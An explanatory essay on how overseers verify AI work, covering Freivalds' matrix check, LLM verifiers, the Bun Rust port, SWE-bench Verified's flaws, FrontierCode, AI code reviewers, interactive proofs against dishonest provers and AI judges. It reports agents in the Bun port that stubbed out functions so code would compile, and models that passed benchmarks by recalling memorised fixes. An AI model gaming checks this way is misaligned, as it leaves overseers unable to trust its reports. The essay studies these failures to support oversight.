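Suppose an AI multiplies two square matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports the product C. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick random check that lets an overseer test C without multiplying A by B. She makes a list r by flipping a coin to choose 0 or 1 for each entry. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If the two lists differ, C is wrong.

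For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI reports 51 instead of 50.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

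The four lists are equally likely, so the wrong product has a 50% chance of passing. No wrong product of any size has a higher chance. To see why, let D = AB − C and suppose the entry of D in row i and column j isn't zero. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Changing the jth coin from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so the ith entry can't be zero both times. For any results of the other coins, at least one of the two results for the jth coin therefore exposes the error.

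If the overseer repeats the check k times with new coin flips, a correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. The check doesn't save work for 2 by 2 matrices, since one round takes up to 12 multiplications and computing the product directly takes 8. For large matrices, it takes far fewer multiplications than computing the product. The table below assumes 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of whole numbers and a single wrong entry in C.

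| Check | Multiplications, at most | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole product | 1 billion | 0 |
| Recompute 60,000 random entries | 60 million | 94% |
| Freivalds' check, 1 round | 3 million | 50% |
| Freivalds' check, 20 rounds | 60 million | About 1 in a million |

Recomputing random entries is a poor way to find one wrong entry in a million, because it works only if that entry is picked. Each round of Freivalds' check combines about half of the columns, chosen at random, so it has an even chance of including the wrong entry wherever it is.

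The overseer has to flip the coins after the AI has committed to an answer. If the AI knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. So the overseer needs information that the AI lacks.

Testing small cases of a mathematical claim provides no comparable guarantee. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime passes forty tests in a row, from n = 0 to n = 39, but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check are much stronger evidence because each round has at least an even chance of catching any wrong product.

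### Language models as checkers

Developers also use language models to check answers, but they have to measure a model's error rate by experiment rather than derive it from a theorem. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. A verifier model received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them and judged whether the answer was correct.

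They measured each verifier's gain, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and a verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, so the gain is 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepted everything, the gain would be zero. The gain predicts how much accuracy would improve if the model kept trying each problem until the verifier accepted an answer.

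Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models from other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes, much as lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel. Stronger models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. All the models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the gains may be larger or smaller for today's best systems.

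Verifiers' gains also depended on the task, and were larger on mathematics problems, Sudoku and 3-SAT than on matrix products and questions about facts, science or common sense. Lu and colleagues say this is partly because Sudoku and 3-SAT take exponential time to solve but much less to check, while checking a matrix product isn't much faster than computing it. Both parts of this explanation need correcting.

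Freivalds' check is a shortcut for checking matrix products, if the overseer accepts a tiny chance of error. The low gains might mean only that the models redid the multiplication, or that the matrices were too small for the shortcut to help. Nobody had proved that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and the 2026 refutation showed that it doesn't. Checking a solution is still far quicker than any known way of finding one.

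Their explanation for the factual questions is more convincing. They argue that checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. A verifier that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't tell whether 1648 is right, however carefully it checks.

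## Software checked by tests or against an original

Sometimes an AI agent writes a program that only has to behave the same way as an older one, which then serves as something close to an answer key. An overseer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results without knowing how the agent wrote the new one. Usually no original exists, so the overseer depends on tests that somebody wrote, or on a person's judgment of whether a change belongs in the project.

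### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in the language Zig, and they kept finding crashes and memory leaks that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days. This is an insider's account, since Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

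The finished change added just over a million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully in that time. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's test suite. The tests are written in a variant of JavaScript, and they run some code in Bun and compare the result with the expected one, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, the suite makes 1,386,826 checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, after confirming by hand that the tests were really running. He had also read a good deal of the new code next to the old.

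Whether the port is acceptable depends on how it behaves on every possible input, but the suite tests only the inputs its writers chose. An overseer who sees only the test results can't distinguish two ports that agree on those inputs and differ on another. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it, all of which the team has since fixed.

| Situation | Zig version | Rust port |
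|---|---|---|
| Text that uses two bytes per character but has an odd number of bytes | Ignored the last byte | Crashed |
| Very large project | Room for 8.4 million long file names | Room for 270,272 |
| Editing certain web projects with the release version of Bun | Page updated | Page broke |
| Interactive list of package updates | "oxfmt" | "oxfmtr" |

The web-project failure came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true while the program runs. Bun's developers had put a necessary step inside one. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but the Rust command that replaced the assertion runs it only in the debug version, which developers use for testing. An overseer who tried only the debug version would not have seen the failure.

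The suite also rejected behavior that was arguably better. One test supplied a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error. The Rust port uses less memory per level, so it read the file and failed the test.

Using an original as the specification means accepting its faults. The last Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory every time it bundled a sample project, and a port with the same leak could have passed the same tests. The team found such leaks with separate tools. It also put the port through 11 rounds of security review and set up fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and looks for crashes. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing doesn't need an original, because a crash is wrong whatever the old program did. But a program can expose a password without crashing, so fuzzing doesn't replace the security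 reviews.

Testing the code, even with the million checks, can't show whether people can read and maintain it. Sumner argues that they can because the agents translated Bun almost line by line, so anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. That is plausible, but it rests on the team's judgment.

Users eventually try many inputs that the tests left out. Willison (2026) found the Rust port inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices. Use on that scale is a much broader trial than any test suite, but users suffer from the failures it exposes.

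### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of commercial video games have a stricter way to compare programs. Companies usually sell only machine code, the bytes that a compiler produces from the source. In 2026 hobbyists increasingly gave the job of recovering the source to AI agents. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) reports that the job suits agents because the result can be checked automatically against the original.

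In the strictest version, the agent writes source code for one part of the game, a compiler turns it into machine code, and a program compares the bytes with those in the original. If all the bytes match, the rebuilt part does the same thing as the original on every input, including ones nobody has tried. The overseer can ignore the agent's reasoning and how many attempts it made. Bun's developers couldn't use this method, because Zig and Rust compilers produce different bytes even from equivalent source code.

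An exact match still leaves the quality of the source code open. These two lines can produce identical machine code:

```
player.health -= damage;
a1.b7 -= c2;
```

The compiler discards the names, so comparing bytes can't show whether the agent worked out what the numbers mean. A matching copy will also have any security hole that was in the original. If the hobbyists only want a game that plays like the original, or can't obtain the compiler its developers used, they have to compare behavior on chosen inputs, which can again miss errors that appear only on rare inputs.

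### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

Most programming work is meant to change what a program does, so overseers can't fully check the new version just by comparing it with the old one. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for coding agents, uses tests instead. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent receives a user's report and the project's code from before the developers fixed it.

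OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of hidden tests grade the agent's change. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the change, which shows that the features those tests cover still work. A change has to pass every test in both sets. The tests don't check how the agent found the fix or how the code is written.

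In that February 2026 post, OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

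| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | Tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests demand features missing from the description | 18.8% | Developers fixed three problems at once, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

In the first two rows, the tests reject correct work because they depend on facts that the agent was never given. This reverses the usual information gap, in which the overseer lacks information that the agent has. An agent could fix the reported problem and still fail because it named its function `read_annotation` and the tests use a different name.

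OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The audit was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests that accept bad changes, because models would tend to pass those problems, giving OpenAI no reason to select them. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

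### Passing the check without doing the task

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that this option might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, so it apparently remembered the project's history.

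To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each benchmark problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it learned what worked. GPT-5 could see the original fix, and in the strongest cases a separate judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. Each of the three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

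Passing tests doesn't show whether an agent worked out a fix or remembered it. The difference may not matter to a developer who just wants the bug fixed, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the agent will do on a new problem. More tests of the same fix wouldn't help, because a remembered fix would pass those too. OpenAI's solution is to use problems that were never published.

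An agent can also pass a check by doing less than its overseer wanted. Early in the Bun port, Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, which a compiler can check. Some replaced functions that caused errors with stubs, functions that don't do their job, so that the code compiled. Sumner also noticed suspiciously long comments defending workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He reports that the behavior stopped within a few hours. Bun's test suite could also have exposed a stub, but only if a test used that function.

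Sumner doesn't count the stubs, and a single anecdote can't show how often agents do this. It does show that the cause can be ordinary. A stub satisfies the literal request to make the code compile, so an agent can write one without intending to deceive anyone.

### Would the maintainer accept it?

Passing the tests is often not enough to get a change merged, meaning accepted into a project's shared code. Maintainers, the developers who look after the project, make that decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would have turned down.

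A benchmark from the coding company Cognition tries to grade code changes as a maintainer would. Maintainers write the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, and spend more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

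| Question | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the agent's choice of names |
| Are the agent's own tests any use? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does everything else still work? | Runs the project's own building and checking commands |
| Does the change stay within its task? | Limits which files and how many lines may change |
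| Is the code well written? | Has a language model compare the change with the maintainer's written criteria |

The rule about the agent's own tests makes sense because a test that passes on both the broken and the fixed code is no evidence that the bug is gone. Adapting the hidden tests deals with cases like `get_annotation`, but the verdict then depends on a language model changing the names without changing anything important. Each task's author also looks for weak criteria by trying to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and by writing an unusual but valid one to see whether the grader rejects it.

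One task asks for a new command, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines with the older command, `std::cerr`. Users would see the same text, so no test of the program's current behavior would fail. The maintainer would still object, because if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, all but the first line would go to the wrong place.

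The maintainer knows what people are likely to change next and who will have to understand the code when they do. She also knows the project's habits, such as which existing function to reuse and which parts a small fix shouldn't touch. An agent can infer some of this from the code, but she may be the only one who knows the rest until she writes it down. The grader can then apply her criteria without asking her again. Forty hours of preparation makes sense for a benchmark task that dozens of models will attempt, but for a single change she would be better off reading the change herself.

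Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, largely keeps this method. It has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. It puts particular weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements an agent should be able to work out for itself. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. A test written only from the user's report would miss the second bug.

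Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the score isn't the share of the model's changes that maintainers would accept. The share that clears every blocker is probably higher.

Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the real project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews kept finding overlooked cases in the merged code. During one automated audit, an agent found a security hole in a solution that a project had accepted. So although a maintainer's approval is a better standard than passing the tests, it doesn't guarantee that the code is correct.

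### What a code reviewer needs to see

Most changes have no 40-hour grading scheme, so a reviewer reads them and comments on possible faults. It takes the least work to show the reviewer only the diff, which lists the lines the author added and removed.

Suppose a diff changes a function so that it returns nothing, rather than an empty list, when a shop has no customers. Whether this breaks the program depends on how other files use the function, which the diff doesn't show. If 30 out of 100 such changes break something, a reviewer who sees only diffs can flag them all, which finds 30 errors and raises 70 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 30. A reviewer who has all the project's files can look up each use of the function, and one who can also run the code can test it on a shop with no customers.

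*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at OpenAI. Experienced engineers judged AI reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many important problems when given only the diff, but it also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it also had the repository and could run code. Further training for code review improved the results again.

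Changing only the reviewer's instructions reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as in the refund shop. A reviewer asked to share as many findings as possible finds more real errors, but also raises more false alarms, than one asked for only the most serious and certain findings. OpenAI added the repository and the ability to run code at the same time, so the comparison with the diff alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

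The engineers' judgments are uncertain as well. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She once dismissed an AI's comment on her own old code, then investigated for an hour and found that the AI had been right.

OpenAI chose to miss some errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

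P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 by breaking concentration. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 23% chance of being correct. A comment about a typing error that would waste only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct.

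During training, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance and accepts more false alarms from an automatic check to miss fewer problems, since no developer has to read the comments. The check can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of everyday code often has to guess what the developer wanted.

Once in use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. Authors altered their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures are only a rough guide to accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one, and the figures don't count errors that the reviewer missed.

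Trębacz and colleagues looked at missed errors separately, using bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. When they cut its compute further, its accuracy fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The experiment can't measure how many bugs both people and the reviewer overlook. This is a particular concern because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and may have the same blind spots in both roles.

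In the Bun port, Sumner gave the reviewing agents only the diff and told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately released memory that the library still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewer caught the fault from the diff because it had learned in training how that library works, so it did not need to see another file.

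Sumner's choice doesn't conflict with OpenAI's result, because they left out different information. He wanted to keep the writing agent's reasoning from the reviewer, since an agent that has written code tends to argue for it. The project's files don't pose that problem, so a reviewer could reasonably have all of them without the agent's explanations.

Even then, some facts would be missing. Trębacz notes that reviewers never have the developer's exact intentions and often lack the full environment in which the code will run. A change that removes a discount from a shop's checkout page could be a serious bug or what the manager requested that morning. The code is the same in both cases, and running it only confirms that the discount is gone.

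## Claims about data that the checker has not seen

When an AI has studied ten million payments and its overseer can look at only a few thousand, she has nobody to ask about the rest, whereas a code reviewer who can't tell whether a change is a bug or was requested can ask the manager. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who offers a machine-learning model for $1,000,000 and claims it is 80% accurate.

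The buyer can check the 80% accuracy with about 740 random labeled examples, which are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however much data the seller used. But she also wants to know whether 80% is good. If another model of the same kind would reach 95%, she shouldn't buy this one, and testing the seller's model won't show whether such a model exists.

### Questioning a stronger party

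In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful, untrusted prover. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. The verifier's questions can depend on coin flips that the prover can't see, whereas a program such as Lean checks a finished proof.

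Suppose a shop has a million registered customers, and an AI with all the sales records claims that some customers order far more often than others. Half the customers place all the orders, each placing the same number. To check the claim, the overseer flips a coin. On heads, she sends the AI the customer number from a random order, and on tails, a random customer number from the register. The AI has to guess how the coin landed. It guesses "tails" for customers who never order and "heads" for the rest, so it is right 75% of the time.

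If all customers ordered equally often, heads and tails would produce the same mix of numbers, and any AI would be right about the flip only half the time. With 100 flips and a pass mark of 63, an honest AI passes more than 99% of the time, and a dishonest one fails more than 99% of the time. The overseer needs only about 50 real orders. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) explains that the opposite claim, that orders are evenly spread, is much harder to verify.

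### A certificate that no better model exists

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, made the buyer's problem precise. Let L(h) be the share of cases that a model h gets wrong, and let L* be the lowest such share in a given class of models. The class is verifiable if the overseer and an honest prover have feasible procedures that meet two conditions for any source of data:

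- With the honest prover, the overseer accepts a model with L(h) ≤ L* + ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, she accepts a model with L(h) > L* + ε with probability at most δ.

So ε limits how much worse an accepted model may be than the best one in the class, and δ limits how often the procedure fails. If the overseer already knows that some model in the class is nearly perfect, she can test the model she is offered on about 1/ε² examples. Otherwise she needs evidence that L* is high.

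Suppose a bank flags every payment above some cut-off as fraud, and an AI claims to have found a good cut-off. The protocol has three steps:

1. The AI sends its cut-off, $500, and a certificate. The certificate states that frauds under $500 make up 8% of all payments, and that legitimate payments of $500 or more make up another 8%.
2. The overseer draws her own random payments and checks both shares.
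3. She accepts if the shares match and the AI's cut-off is wrong at most twice as often as the certified minimum, with a small allowance for sampling error.

Any lower cut-off would flag all of those legitimate payments, and any higher one would miss all of those frauds. Every cut-off therefore gets at least 8% of payments wrong, so the AI's 16% error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. If the AI were hiding a cut-off that got only 3% wrong, one of the two shares it reported would have to be off by at least 5 percentage points.

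To estimate both shares to within t with probability 1 − δ, the overseer needs at most

m = ln(4/δ) / (2t²)

payments. With t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, that is about 5,500.

The certificate may prove a lower bound that is only half of the true minimum L*, so the guarantee is L(h) ≤ 2L* + ε. The certificate also doesn't save the overseer any payments yet, because she could find a single good cut-off herself with about as many.

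### When checking needs fewer samples

Checking takes fewer payments than learning when the bank sets a separate cut-off for each of d merchants. Learning all the cut-offs takes about d/ε² payments. The certificate now lists two shares for each merchant, and the overseer tests the list as a whole instead of estimating each share. Roughly, she counts how often two of her payments fall into the same category and compares this with the rate expected if the list is correct. A sample of m payments contains about m²/2 pairs, so the number of payments she needs grows with √d rather than d.

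Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, improved the protocol and removed the factor of two. Their prover sends a summary that divides the data into about d/ε small ranges. The overseer tests the summary against her own sample and can then use it to find a nearly optimal model. They also proved a lower bound that holds for any protocol. The table leaves out constant factors and δ, and assumes 10,000 merchants and ε = 0.1.

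| Method | Overseer's samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learn without help | d/ε² | 1 million |
| Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol | √d · ln d / ε⁶ | About 900 million |
| Mutreja and Shafer's protocol | √d / ε^2.5 | About 32,000 |
| Minimum for any protocol | √d / ε² | 10,000 |

On these figures, the original protocol is useless for a real bank, because it needs fewer samples than learning only when d is enormous. Goldwasser and colleagues did expect that its ε⁶ could be improved to ε². The newer protocol needs about 30 times fewer samples than learning. The minimum holds for every class of models if d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The saving is therefore at most quadratic in d.

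This saving requires the honest prover to collect more data. Mutreja and Shafer's bound for its sample is about d² · ln(d/ε) / ε⁴, or more than 10 trillion payments here. A bank that could learn the cut-offs from a million payments would be unlikely to collect that many to convince an overseer.

For some classes of models, an overseer needs almost as many samples to check a model as she would need to learn one. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed such a class with 2d² possible inputs, in which every model answers "no" to exactly half. If the correct answer is always "yes", the best model is the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. An overseer with far fewer than d samples will probably never see the same input twice, so her sample looks the same for many data sources with different best models. She therefore needs at least on the order of d samples, while learning takes only about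 d log d.

This result assumes that the overseer may accept only models from the class. If a looser specification let the AI send the rule "always answer yes" instead, the overseer could test it with only about 1/ε² samples.

### Hiding known answers among the questions

An overseer can also have the AI label data for her. Estimating a model's error rate to within 1 percentage point takes roughly 10,000 labeled examples. In Goldwasser and colleagues' method, she sends the AI mostly unlabeled examples and mixes in some whose labels she already knows, without the AI knowing which ones they are. If the AI gives false labels to 1% of the examples, she has about a 63% chance of catching it with 100 known examples and about a 95% chance with 300.

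The method works even when the AI has more powerful access to the data. Researchers believe that nobody can efficiently learn a broad class of functions, including decision trees, from random examples alone, but an AI can learn them if it can look up the answer for any input it chooses. The overseer has only random examples, so she sends the AI a list of inputs to look up, including a random few whose answers she already knows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) reduced the number of examples she needs so that it no longer grows with the number of input variables.

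*Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that even the smaller number of labels is prohibitive when each label requires a physical experiment. It studies an overseer who can question two competing provers.

### How many customers place orders?

Some claims are about the data itself, such as how many different customers a shop has. Herman and Rothblum consider an overseer who can only sample from a source that produces one of N possible items at a time. Their protocol covers any property that stays the same if the items swap names, including the number of different items and the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next item is. Estimating these without help takes about N/log N samples. With a prover's help, the overseer needs about √N, multiplied by logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the desired precision. For a million customers, N/ln N is about 72,000 and √N is 1,000.

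The overseer sends the AI a sample of orders, and the AI has to tag each one with the share of all orders that come from that customer. If a tenth of the sampled orders are tagged "1 in 100,000", about 10,000 customers each place that share of the orders. Adding up the customer counts for all the tags gives an estimate of the total number of customers.

Suppose the AI gives every order this tag, which implies 100,000 equally active customers. In truth, 30,000 frequent customers place half the orders and 150,000 occasional customers place the other half. The overseer draws fresh orders and counts how many come from customers in her earlier sample. With 2,000 orders in each sample, the tags predict 2,000 × 2,000 / 100,000 = 40 matches. If the AI had tagged only frequent customers this way, she would see more matches than the tags predict. But here the occasional customers produce fewer matches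 than predicted, which offsets the excess from the frequent customers, so she sees about 40.

The 2022 protocol detects this lie because the entropy is higher than the tags imply. The AI has to play a coin-guessing game that it can win only if the entropy is as low as it claims, but even an honest AI would need an impractical amount of computing to play. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023) replaces the game with a simpler test, for which an honest AI's computation is nearly proportional to N.

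In the simpler test, the overseer mixes her orders with an equal number of random names from the register. The AI has to tag every name or mark it "inactive", meaning that the customer never orders. Since 180,000 of the million registered customers order, they make up about 18% of the random names, but the AI's claim implies 10%. To match its claim, the AI has to mark many active customers as inactive without knowing which names came from orders. An occasional customer's name has a 77% chance of having come from an order, and a frequent customer's has a 94% chance. Each false "inactive" is therefore likely to contradict an order that the overseer holds, and she rejects if she finds even one contradiction.

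The AI could try more complicated lies with many different tags, but the two tests together rule them out. Take all the orders with the same tag q, and let p be the true frequency of the customer behind each order. The count of matches forces the average of p to equal q, and the random names force the average of 1/p to equal 1/q. But for any positive numbers,

average(p) × average(1/p) ≥ 1,

with equality only if p is the same every time. The AI can therefore pass both tests exactly only if all its tags are true. In the example, the averages are 1/100,000 and 180,000, so their product is 1.8. Real samples fluctuate, so the overseer has to tolerate small discrepancies and can rule out only substantial lies.

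The overseer needs at least roughly √N samples, because until some customer appears twice, she can't test a claim that orders are evenly spread. Biswas, Bun and colleagues call this requirement an inherent problem of such protocols and give the overseer a stronger kind of access to the data. For emails, N is so large that she might never see the same one twice. She could sort the emails into a few hundred categories and check claims about those, but she would learn nothing about differences within a category.

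Sending real orders to the AI can also expose private information. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) develops ways to protect the overseer's sample.

### Checks on trained models

Nobody knows the lowest error rate that a large neural network could reach, so a seller can rarely prove that a model comes close to it. Mutreja and Shafer propose a weaker guarantee, that the model does about as well as a named algorithm would on average. This suits buyers who would be happy with the usual training method but don't want to collect the data themselves.

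*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies interactive proofs to estimates of how training data affects a model's predictions. The AI performs about 1/ε³ evaluations, and the overseer repeats a random subset of them. This saves her computation but doesn't give her information she lacked. Her work falls to about 1/ε², which is roughly a tenth as much when ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

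In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to act as the prover, because a model's average accuracy can't provide assurance about a particular answer. For example, a model that gives 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 could add that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. This equation shows that any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 12. The overseer has the whole question, so she can confirm without sampling that 12 divides both numbers and is therefore their greatest common divisor.

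### The overseer's own sample

These guarantees about unseen data all fail if the overseer gets her sample from the prover. An AI could invent ten million payments that fit its certificate, and every test would pass no matter how many of them she sampled. A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program wouldn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the seller could have run it correctly on skewed data, or that the training could have gone as planned and still produced a poor model.

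The checker needs samples that she or somebody she trusts has drawn independently from the source the claim is about. For example, last year's payments won't do if fraudsters have since changed their methods. The labels must be correct, and the AI must not be able to predict her random choices. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) also relies on the verifier's own data to constrain what a prover can claim about a model, since a developer can manipulate an evaluation by choosing the data.

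A bank can meet these conditions by having its staff investigate a random selection of payments. A company that has an AI sort a million documents can also meet them if it can open any document and somebody can judge its category. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that scientists could check some kinds of study with less new data than a full replication takes, but the scientists would have to collect that data themselves. An overseer can't meet the conditions if the AI's company owns the only records, or if an agent summarizes web pages and also chooses which pages the overseer sees.

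The guarantees also apply to a source of data as a whole, whereas an overseer often has to judge a single action. The shop could investigate a random sample of refunds to estimate how often its agent pays for dropped kettles, but it still couldn't tell whether the customer now asking for $40 had dropped hers.

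## Answers judged without the documents they came from

A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. An AI judge, a language model acting as the overseer, read the reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong with it. When it also read the passages, it objected that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Human annotators had also marked the reply as an error.

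A careful refusal to guess looks the same whether or not the passages contain the answer, so the judge needed to see the passages to know whether they did. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much worse judges perform without such material.

### The same judge with and without the source

The experiments used seven public benchmarks covering question answering, summaries, translation, instructions and arithmetic. In each comparison, a "blind" judge saw the output, and an "informed" judge also saw the material that the output had to be faithful to, such as retrieved passages or a news article. Both judges were the same model with the same instructions, so any difference between their verdicts came from the extra material or random variation.

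The main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. A judge that flags everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing at random. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

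Paying for a better judge made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the documents it scored 0.587 against 0.575. With the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.795. Three judges are too few to establish a ceiling on scores without the documents. A newer model that knows more about the world might score higher, but no model can work out from general knowledge what a customer wrote in a private message.

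The source helped much less when it was long. On summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised the judge's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge had all the relevant facts but apparently couldn't use them, so the remaining errors came from a lack of skill rather than missing information.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 37 predictions, with 83 separately testable parts, before running the experiments to test them. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. Of the 81 parts they tested, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the predictions came from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. For example, none of the quantities they calculated from information theory predicted how much the source would help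 on a particular question.

These failures don't affect the basic condition for a correct verdict, which isn't a prediction of how much any given fact will help. But they do mean that the study's value is in its measurements. All three researchers work for Hosho, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in AI evaluation. The result on the 1,100 claims seems the most trustworthy, because people outside the study had labeled the claims and the documents helped in all eleven datasets the claims came from.

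### Parts of the source, and substitutes for it

A judge can find almost as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers. The judge found 92.7% of the real errors when it saw the full source and 90.8% when it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim. Those sentences made up 11% of the source.

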